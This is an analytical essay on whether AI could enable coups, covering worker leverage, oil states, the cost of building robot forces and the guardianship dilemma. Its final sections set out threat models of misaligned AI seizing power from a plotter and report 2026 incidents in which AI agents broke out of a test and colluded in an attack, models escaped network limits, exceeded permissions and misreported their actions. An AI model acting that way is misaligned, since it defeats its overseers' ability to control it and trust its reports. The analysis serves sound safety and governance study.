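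Twelve years later, in July 1932, German unions decided against another general strike when the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree from the president to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. More than five million people were out of work, so strikers had reason to fear that others would take their jobs. The law was also less clear. Brecht points out that Kapp had acted against the constitutional president, whereas Papen had been appointed by the president. Historians still disagree about whether a strike could have succeeded. But a leader who attempted an executive coup with AI might have both of Papen's advantages, a legal office and a supply of replacement workers.

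### From taxes and strikes to votes

Workers' bargaining power may also explain why many people have a vote to defend. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that people demanded representation because their rulers tried to tax them (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). A king needed money, usually for a war. His subjects could hide their wealth or produce less, and collecting taxes by force was expensive. It was often cheaper to ask an assembly of taxpayers to consent and give it some say over policy in return. Because the king would need money again, he had a reason to keep the bargain.

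Taxation does not always lead people to demand representation. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the region had led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. People can withhold taxes, but they still have to organise and ask for representation in exchange for paying them.

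Strikes worked in a similar way in industrial countries. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. Riots threatened the elites' safety, and strikes stopped their factories.

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites extended the vote instead of paying workers more. Workers are strong while they are on the streets, but once they go home, an employer or government can take back whatever it promised. The vote gave workers a way to defend a concession when no strike was under way.

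### How long a ruler can outlast a strike

Suppose a state collects 100 a month, 80 of it from taxes on workers. A strike that halves those taxes cuts the state's revenue by 40 per cent. If only 20 comes from workers, the same strike cuts revenue by 10 per cent. In the table, each state also has savings of 120 to cover the shortfall.

| Where the 100 comes from | Lost each month | How long the savings last |
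|---|---|---|
| 80 from workers, 20 from other sources that the strike doesn't affect | 40 | 3 months |
| 20 from workers, 80 from companies run by machines | 10 | 12 months |
| 20 from workers, 40 from companies run by machines, 40 from companies that need workers | 30 | 4 months |

Few strikers could go a year without wages, so the ruler in the second row can wait for them to give up. In the third row, the strike also halves the taxes from companies that need workers. A strike therefore threatens that state almost as much as the first, even though it taxes workers as lightly as the second. A ruler can depend on workers more than the share of revenue that comes directly from them suggests.

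Even the first ruler might survive, because he doesn't have to protect everyone from the shortfall. If his army and essential supporters cost 50 a month, he can pay them from the remaining 60 and cut schools and hospitals instead. A strike is most dangerous to him when it stops something his supporters can't do without, such as electricity or food.

### States that live on oil

Some states already get much of their income from something that few of their people help to produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, and most sell oil. The "resource curse" is the idea that such wealth harms a country's economy or politics.

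Ross tested the political part of this idea with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, and found that states more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. He considered three explanations. Oil lets a government tax people lightly and buy support, so they have less reason to demand a say. It also pays for more police and soldiers. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

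Some evidence for the first explanation comes from individual countries. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and pressure for political representation grew.

A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013), cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. It also reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. But most of the studies it reviews suggest that oil mainly keeps existing autocracies in power, and the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is weaker. If income from AI worked the same way, it would help a usurper keep power more than it would help him seize it.

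Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute that there is a political curse. They argue that most earlier studies compared countries over short periods, so the results could reflect lasting differences between the countries that had nothing to do with oil. For example, a country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries and so end up both autocratic and dependent on oil. When they followed countries over much longer periods, some back to 1800, they found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship and, if anything, was associated with more democracy.

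Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that such a long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry, and Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats only after they controlled the money. If they are right, a rich AI industry in a ruler's country would give him little independence unless he could tax it or take it over.

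Latin America doesn't fit the oil curse even in recent decades. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that where a few people own most of the wealth, oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich so heavily, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. Income from AI could have the same effect if the government received enough of it.

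Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived an oil boom. It adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and universal suffrage in 1913, decades before an oil company found the country's first giant North Sea field in 1969. Voters, courts and a professional civil service were therefore already in place to decide what happened to the money. Oil now provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia (Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025).

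Norway's example is encouraging but limited. Most of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, including heavy taxes on wages and spending, and the country still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and engineers. The example shows that democracy can survive when the state depends less on its people, but not what would happen if the state didn't need their work at all.

Autocracies with oil also differ greatly from one another in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

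Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to spend on welfare based on the threats they see to their rule. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had a strong reason to win people over. Because of oil, he didn't need most people's taxes, but he still had to fear revolt. A ruler with obedient machines for police might not need people's taxes or fear their revolt, and so have neither reason to be generous.

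### If machines do most of the work

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states and economies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labour. If machines become better and cheaper at almost everything, companies and governments will replace people to keep up with their competitors. Unions will then lose leverage, and states will rely on taxes from AI profits.

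Workers could lose their bargaining power without anyone plotting a takeover. That loss could make a later takeover easier by removing the threat of a strike. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that welfare payments would solve the problem, because a government that funds them with money from AI would no longer need taxes from the citizens who rely on it for income.

Drago and Laine describe a similar process, which they call the intelligence curse, in which powerful organisations that get their income from AI lose their reason to invest in people. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office workers and then to replace more senior ones. Their argument assumes that AI and robots will eventually do all the work of the economy, the army and the civil service. They think this would make the curse stronger than the oil curse, because an oil state still needs some people to extract the oil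 and expects it to run out one day.

Carvalho also assumes that AI as capable as people at mental work, and humanoid robots for physical work, would replace workers very extensively. He calls the result a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. In one of his examples, a rich family owns a car factory. Today the family sells the cars and pays tax on the profits, the wages and much of what it buys. If it instead used the factory to build robots that grew its food and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

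Kulveit and his co-authors expect income from AI to make the state independent of its citizens, but Carvalho thinks the state might struggle to collect that income. He also suggests that AI companies could in effect go on strike, by cutting off a country that relied on their systems. A ruler who no longer needed workers could then have to bargain with a few suppliers, which would limit his power without giving any of it to ordinary people.

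### The power that workers might keep

Automation short of the extreme these writers describe could make some workers more powerful. If machines did nine tenths of a country's work but could not run without the people who did the rest, a strike by those people would stop everything, and fewer people would have to coordinate it. But a ruler can afford to pay each member of a small group more, as he can with a small winning coalition, so these workers might use their position to get rich instead of defending anyone else's rights.

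A ruler can sometimes replace even essential workers quickly enough to survive a strike. In December 2002 opponents of Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's elected president, organised a strike to force him out. Much of the state oil company's staff joined, and oil production collapsed. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of the company's employees, restarted production with soldiers and loyal staff, and was still in office when the strike ended after two months. The replacements could be worse than the people they replaced, as long as they were good enough for him to outlast the strike. AI that no employer would choose in normal times could be useful to a ruler in the same way.

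People may also keep power that doesn't come from their work. Most pensioners neither work nor strike, but democratic governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. People could also own shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund. *The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, so a change in economic incentives doesn't by itself determine what a society will do, but it still predicts that incentives will outweigh this inertia in the long run.

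This reply is stronger against a slow loss of influence than against a coup. Voting and property rights can last for decades after people lose the bargaining power behind them, as long as the government respects those rights. Someone who seizes power illegally does not respect them, so people need another way to resist. Germany already had an elected government in 1920, but it had to flee the capital during a coup. Workers and officials restored it to power by refusing to cooperate with the coup's leaders.

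Workers could still do much the same in late 2026, because people still maintain the power lines, drive the lorries and staff the hospitals. In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for when state budgets start to look more like those of oil producers. A ruler who wanted to be safe from strikes today would first need machines to replace the strikers, and would need many of the same workers to build them.

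## The cost of building the means to take power

No state yet has machines that could replace its soldiers or keep a country running through a general strike. Anyone who wanted to rule with such machines would have to build them or take them from someone who had. The sceptic argues that this would be too expensive and difficult. Besides raising the money, a plotter would have to find suppliers, wait for factories and hide the project's purpose.

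### What a plotter would have to pay for

Developers train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips. Forethought, citing a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues, expects the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and thinks data centres could cost hundreds of billions. The biggest companies already spend on that scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

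Data centres also need a lot of electricity. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. The chips come from very few suppliers. Most of the advanced ones are made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on machines sold by a single Dutch company.

Robotics is much less advanced. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. They also made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because production started from almost nothing. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the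 robots can't yet do much useful work.

Reliability is another problem. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many industrial customers expect a robot to work 99.99 per cent of the time. The manufacturer Agility has achieved this in some specific applications, but not with a robot that does many kinds of work. A plotter could accept a lower standard, because a force of 2,000 robots can carry on after losing 20 to breakdowns, whereas one stopped machine can halt a production line. But his robots would have to do the hardest kind of general-purpose work, coping with stairs, crowds and people trying to disable them.

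Someone then has to manufacture the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, so the world's entire current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

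### Why these costs might rule out a takeover

A private robot army would need a lot of electricity, parts from specialised suppliers, building permits and years of work, and each of these gives someone outside the plot a chance to ask what it is for. Steckler makes this argument about AI systems that might build their own arsenal, whether in their own factories, in factories they had taken over, or by persuading people to manufacture it. He expects the physical bottlenecks to take a long time to overcome, and people to become more alert to the danger in the meantime. A human plotter would face the same bottlenecks.

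Steckler thinks the worst outcomes are improbable because many unlikely things would all have to happen, though he doesn't think any single obstacle is insurmountable. If a plot had to get past five independent obstacles and had a 50 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. But the obstacles may not be independent. If AI good enough to overcome the first one raised the chance of overcoming each of the others to 90 per cent, the plot would succeed about 33 per cent of the time.

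Fukuyama gives a reason to think better AI would not remove all the obstacles at once. He argues that what holds back economic growth today is the difficulty of getting things done in the material world, not a shortage of intelligence. A machine might design a better mousetrap, but someone still has to make it. Designers have always had to build things, watch them fail and try again, and he thinks no amount of intelligence could simulate physical objects well enough to replace this process. He also thinks the success of internet companies has misled people, because software spreads more easily than manufactured goods.

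His other example is political. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. The city can't build one because residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs sell water at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to remove them.

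Fukuyama was writing about growth, and his points apply unevenly to a takeover. The political point is a serious problem for a plotter, who needs officials and landowners to cooperate while he builds his machines, but can't force them to until the machines are built. The point about trial and error also matters, because the plotter would have to test weapons and robots physically, and tests can attract attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is far more optimistic about the speed of progress, but it also expects AI to help least where research needs slow or expensive experiments.

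Fukuyama warns that rapid growth would exhaust land, water and energy. A shortage of raw materials might prevent an economy from growing tenfold, but it is much less likely to prevent someone from building a small army of 2,000 robots. At 80 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 160 tonnes in total, about as much as 107 cars.

### What 2,000 robots would cost to run

Forethought, citing Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), gives the cost of running a humanoid robot today as $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and expects this to fall below $1 once factories produce robots in large numbers. Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, and that manufacturing costs fall by about 20 per cent whenever production doubles. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings.

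| Cost per robot per hour | At $100,000 per robot | At $10,000 per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, spread over three years | $3.81 | $0.38 |
| Maintenance | $3.81 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running the AI | $10.00 | about $0.01 |
| Total | about $17.65 | about $0.80 |

More than half of today's cost is for running the AI. Todd put this part at $10, based on the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. He expects it to become negligible within six years, because developers have been making AI about three times as efficient every year.

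At $18 per robot per hour, running 2,000 robots around the clock would cost $864,000 a day, or about $315 million a year. The four technology companies planned to spend that much every four hours in 2026. At $1 per robot per hour, the force would cost $48,000 a day, or $17.5 million a year. Its motors and electronics would use about 0.6 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the power Colossus 2 uses.

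Running cost therefore does not prevent someone from having such a force, though it would matter for a much larger one. A million robots at $18 an hour would cost about $158 billion a year, which few governments could afford. At $1 an hour, they would cost about $9 billion a year.

Making 2,000 robots would not take a huge factory either, once a working design existed. Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory now makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, so it would need between 4 and 13 years to make 2,000. But Denain and Rivière think it could eventually make about 6,000 a year, which would cut the time to four months. The robots would use about 0.4 per cent of a year's supply of the scarcest reducers.

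But nobody can buy a robot soldier at any price. The $18 is for a machine that, in Todd's words from January 2025, barely has "the dexterity of a toddler". The research needed to turn it into something that could guard a ministry would cost about the same whether the result was one robot or a million. If that research cost $20 billion (an invented figure), a plotter who paid for it himself and built 2,000 robots would spend $10 million on research per robot. If a company sold ten million robots for ordinary work, the research would cost $2,000 per robot, and its customers would pay for it.

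Two thousand robots would also be a small force for seizing a country. They would outnumber the rebels who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, but those rebels lost once the emperor turned the rest of the army against them. Replacing an army the size of America's would take more than two million robots. The current supply of reducers limits world production, so building that many would take at least four years, even if nobody else bought a robot.

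### When somebody else has already paid

High costs stop most people from building advanced AI, but not the people most likely to misuse it. Forethought compares the AI industry to a natural monopoly, an industry that tends to end up with a single supplier because starting up is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. As costs rise and competitors drop out, the heads of the remaining companies control a larger share of the strongest AI. High costs could therefore make a takeover attempt by a company's chief executive more dangerous, even though they protect the public from a lone fanatic.

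However, a chief executive spends other people's money. Shareholders and lenders will pay for a $50 billion data centre if they expect customers to use it, but they would question $1 billion spent on machines that no customer had ordered.

He might not need their approval for anything unusual, because he could turn commercial equipment to other uses. A data centre that answers customers' questions can also run weapons research, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing from the building or its electricity bill. Robots are harder to repurpose. A warehouse robot has no weapons or protection, and it hasn't been trained to deal with people who fight back. Car companies switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War, but this took years, and they did it openly for their governments.

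A head of state needs to spend the least. The helicopters and special forces that President Yoon sent to the National Assembly in Seoul already belonged to South Korea. If he had wanted robots instead, he could have asked for them in the defence budget and given an ordinary military reason. Money would not be the problem, but armies change their equipment slowly, so a president might leave office before the robots arrived.

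### The argument for a rapid, secret build-out

Forethought argues that AI could make a private army quick to build and easy to hide. Once AI can do research by itself, a single project could do more work on military technology in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once AI and robots can also do the physical work, the project could build its designs without human employees who might report it.

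Forethought considers two kinds of plotter. A head of state or senior officer might misuse the rules for buying equipment to build up a personal guard. The head of an AI company might convert its civilian factories to make weapons, as in Forethought's fictional scenario. In the second case, the factories are visible and hardly anything is secret except their purpose, so thousands of people could work in them without knowing anything that would expose a plot.

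For either plan to work, one group must have far better AI than anyone else and keep it to itself for long enough. Its AI must be able to design weapons that work with little testing, and robots must be able to make them. The authorities must also fail to notice or fail to act in time. None of these conditions holds in late 2026, and Forethought does not claim otherwise.

The first stage of automated industry might also need more workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will begin by giving human labourers individual instructions and adjusting the plan as they work. This could happen quickly because it needs no new robots, and the essay suggests that it might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. But it "will involve lots of humans doing physical labour", so a project at this stage would have a large workforce who could see what they were building.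 An AI manager could give each worker such a small task that few understood the whole project, though people assembling weapons would probably guess what they were making.

### How fast robots could build more robots

The next stage is factories that robots run without people. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that these factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Binder (2026) reaches a similar result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using standard data on American industry to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the mental work that people do.

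Binder explains the method in *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an episode of Forethought's podcast. Economists keep tables of how much each industry buys from every other, and these show what an economy has to produce to make more machines and buildings. If workers cost nothing and all the output went back into expansion, machines that could make their own replacements in a year would double in number every year. Binder thinks this holds even under heavy regulation and that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier, which directly contradicts Fukuyama.

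Even growth this fast would not help a small secret project much. A plotter with 2,000 hidden robots would have to double that number ten times to reach two million, about the number of US troops.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to get from 2,000 to 2 million |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 1 month | 10 months |

A plotter whose robots doubled in number every year would have to keep a growing factory secret for a decade. To finish within a year, he would need them to double about every month, far faster than Binder expects. He could start with more robots, but a larger project is harder to hide, and the large industries that would benefit most from rapid growth are publicly known.

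An open build-up could be much faster, though estimates of its speed vary widely. Todd calculates that the world's car factories process about 135 billion kilograms of material a year. If they were converted to make 80-kilogram robots and were half as efficient, they could produce about a billion a year, perhaps reaching that rate in under five years. He calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years, even if production doubled every year.

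Denain and Rivière get much lower numbers by counting parts instead of weight. They imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. By the end of 2030, they think humanoid production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Production would then have to double every three and a half months to get from 10 million to Todd's billion in two more years. American tank production in the Second World War, supported by a whole economy, doubled about every five and a half months.

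The lower estimate is better supported, because a car factory full of steel can't make robots without reducers, and Todd warns that a part like this could become the bottleneck. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Forethought's scenario depends on AI doing the work of those engineers and managers, and on robots building robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion between two and ten times as fast as past ones, but no evidence yet narrows that range.

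Others expect the process to be slower. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimates that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair would take 10 to 20 years. He points to Waymo, whose self-driving cars basically work but will still take years to replace most taxis. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* accepts that superintelligence may come soon, but doubts that the economy would then grow as fast as it does in one published scenario, by 50 per cent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 per cent a year until 2037.

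Small drones are the main exception to the argument from slow factories. Ukraine's producers began in small workshops and raised output to more than two million a year without traditional factories. Drones also don't need the scarce reducers. But Ukraine did this openly, with the support of its government and much of its population, and a secret project could not recruit a nation's workshops. Drones would also be a poor substitute for police or officials in running a country after a takeover.

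How long a build-up takes matters only relative to how long others need to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if technology moves ten times as fast while people think at the same speed, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and legislatures also have fixed timetables. A government might fail to respond in time to a robot industry that took three years to become dangerous, even though three years is plenty of time by today's standards. It might spend the first two years welcoming the jobs and tax revenue, and the third arguing about what the law allowed.

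### Which routes depend on building something

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In three of them, the state has already bought the machines, and the plotter gives them orders, has built a secret loyalty into them, or hacks them. Only the fourth, the build-out, requires him to supply his own force. The table also lists some routes that need no military AI.

| Route | Who pays for the machines | What the cost does |
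|---|---|---|
| A president sends human soldiers against the legislature | Nobody, since he needs none | Nothing |
| A leader removes checks on his power with AI advice, propaganda and surveillance | Mostly companies and the state, for other purposes | Very little |
| A president gives illegal orders to an automated army | Taxpayers | Delays him until the army exists |
| A company's chief executive uses secret loyalties or hacking to control an automated army | Taxpayers, while his company pays for the AI | Delays him, and limits the attempt to companies with the best AI |
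| A company's chief executive builds an army in secret | The company | Probably stops him with today's technology |
| A company or country outgrows everyone else | Its own profits | Slows it at the start, then less as it grows |

The cost argument is strong against the private army. That route would require a very large advance in robotics, and even then a force large enough to hold a country would be too large to hide. Outgrowing the rest of the world economically would take even longer, but it needs no secrecy as long as it looks like ordinary commercial success.

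The cost argument barely applies to a president who already has an army, because his difficulty is getting his orders carried out. It would also be weak once a legislature had paid for an automated force for ordinary defence. The most expensive part of the plan would then be complete, and anyone who wanted to misuse the force would only have to make sure that it obeyed them.

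## Whether a ruler could keep control of the machines

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. So far the guards have always been people. A ruler who replaced them with machines would escape the dilemma only if the machines were more dependable. If they weren't, he might use them to seize a country and then lose control of it to them.

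### How rulers have handled their armies

Police and security services handle most everyday repression in a dictatorship, but they are too few to put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people. The ruler needs soldiers for that. Relying on soldiers is risky because the weapons and privileges that enable them to crush the opposition also enable them to act against the ruler (Svolik 2012, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*).

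Some rulers therefore keep the army weak. Tunisia's presidents, Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept theirs small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When soldiers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed his defence minister. This policy left Ben Ali with little protection when protests overwhelmed his police in the winter of 2010–11. According to Svolik, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled the country.

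Other rulers have paid their armies to stay loyal. Svolik compares the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies run with the money that Roman emperors gave their guards. But if a ruler can't do without the army, it can keep demanding more. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that would have given the army a larger role in rural schools. The army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused.

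Rulers also divide their forces. According to De Bruin's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who maintain presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. But the divisions that make it hard for commanders to coordinate a coup may also prevent them from coordinating a defence.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) built a mathematical model of the choice between a strong army and a safe ruler. The ruler gives a general an army of strength s, where s combines the army's resources and the general's skill. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, and an outside enemy has strength T. The general can stay loyal and fight the enemy, or stage a coup and, if he wins, fight the enemy as the new ruler. His chance of beating the guards is s/(s + 1), and his chance of beating the enemy is s/(s +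 T).

In the charts that accompany the model, the general's payoff is 1 for ruling the country, 0.25 for keeping his present position and 0 for defeat, with 0.3 subtracted if he attempts a coup. Loyalty is then worth 0.25 × s/(s + T), and a coup is worth s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − 0.3.

| Army's strength | Enemy's strength | Army's chance of beating the enemy | Value of loyalty to the general | Value of a coup to him | What he does |
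|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.15 | Stays loyal, but only just |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.41 | Stages a coup |
| 8 | 10 | 44% | 0.11 | 0.10 | Stays loyal |

Against the weaker enemy, the ruler can safely build an army of 3 but not one of 8, so protecting himself from a coup cuts his army's chance of victory from 80 to 60 per cent. Against the stronger enemy he can risk the larger army, because a general who seized power would have to face that enemy himself. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Saddam Hussein, who relaxed his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, when it was fighting for the state's survival.

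They conclude that a ruler is in most danger when he misjudges the threat. If he builds an army of 8 because he expects an enemy of 10, and the general knows that the enemy's strength is only 2, the general will stage a coup. Generals often know more about the enemy than rulers do, because finding out is part of their job.

An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing, as Ben Ali's did. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save the ruler from an uprising.

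### What changes when the guards are machines

An army of machines would free a ruler from some of these worries. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its security forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Robots would have no relatives in that population, and they would lack the motive Paine attributes to competent armies, which is to protect their careers under the next regime.

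But the ruler would also lose his usual means of control, such as promising soldiers a pension or recruiting them from his home town, because these don't work on robots. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI can only simulate loyalty, honour and sacrifice, and regimes will be unable to punish it.

This objection relies too much on how loyalty works in people. A robot that carried out every order would be just as useful to a ruler if it felt nothing. Developers can also shape a system's behaviour through training and test copies of it in thousands of simulated crises, which no ruler could do with a general. But it is hard to know whether a system that obeys in tests will obey when it has real power.

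A ruler could adapt the old methods to machines. Limiting what his machines could do would make them less dangerous to him but also less useful. He could also divide his force among separate AI systems that watch one another, but this would work only if they didn't cooperate against him. An incident in July 2026 suggests that this isn't easy to guarantee. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents all came from one company, though, and systems from competing developers might have more trouble coordinating.

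The ruler would probably also use AI to assess how dangerous his enemies were. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen when the guard knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the same systems provided both his protection and his intelligence, he would have no independent way to tell whether they were exaggerating a threat to get more power from him.

### The case that the plotter would lose to his own AI

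The argument that a human-led takeover would defeat itself through misalignment has five steps.

1. A plotter who wants to manage without most human helpers must give AI systems enough power to seize a country.
2. Most of the people who could supervise those systems would oppose the plot, so he can't use them.
3. The systems therefore have the least human supervision just when they have the most power.
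4. If they are misaligned and capable enough, they can keep that power for themselves.
5. So a plotter with misaligned AI will lose what he tried to take.

In a discussion of Forethought's report on the forum LessWrong, Finnveden argued that plotters have to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time, because most people are against them. Finnveden therefore thinks that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves.

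The second step is weaker for some plotters than for others. A chief executive planning a coup in secret could tell hardly anyone, but a president with millions of devoted voters could probably find a hundred engineers among them who would supervise the machines for him. If he took power through a series of small legal changes, many of his engineers might not realise there was anything to oppose.

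The fourth step depends on whether the systems are misaligned. Finnveden, the commenter mentioned earlier, treated a handover of power to the plotter as evidence that the systems obey. The strength of that evidence depends on how often misaligned systems would also hand over power. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the systems are aligned with the plotter, and that aligned systems always hand over power. A handover then raises the chance of alignment to 91 per cent if misaligned systems would hand over power 10 per cent of the time, but only to 56 per cent if they would do so 80 per cent of the time.

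Another participant in effect favored the higher figure, asking why a human leader who had been useful to misaligned AI in taking over the United States would stop being useful the day after the coup. Finnveden accepted that the AI systems might keep a leader for a while because he was useful in international politics, and that he might believe the whole time that he was in charge. This would be an AI-led takeover because the systems would hold the real power, although the public and the leader might take years to find out.

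Even a ruler whose first machines obeyed him would have to replace them as the technology improved, particularly if other countries were still competing with his. If each new generation had a 95 per cent chance of staying under his control, he would have about a 60 per cent chance of controlling all of the first ten. Finnveden expects that a country with a large lead could soon end the international race, which would let its ruler slow down. He agrees that this wouldn't work if the race were close.

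### How well AI models obeyed in 2026

The likelihood of the fourth step depends on whether developers can make AI do what its operators want, and a good deal of evidence on this emerged in 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters that people need to be able to trust models more as the models do more on their own. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within what users intended.

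The first results were mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse in one kind of test, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, without being asked, attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on. It did this in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

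In late September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that during internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back and did not always describe its actions accurately. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance keeping a model within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A ruler would have the same difficulty, because he would want a force that overcame resistance but always stopped where he told it to.

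Another incident shows how long it can take to stop a system after noticing a problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model meant to work offline got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The lawmakers in Seoul took about that long to vote down martial law.

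After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its network controls and monitoring, but a ruler in the middle of a coup could not suspend his army for that long to fix such problems.

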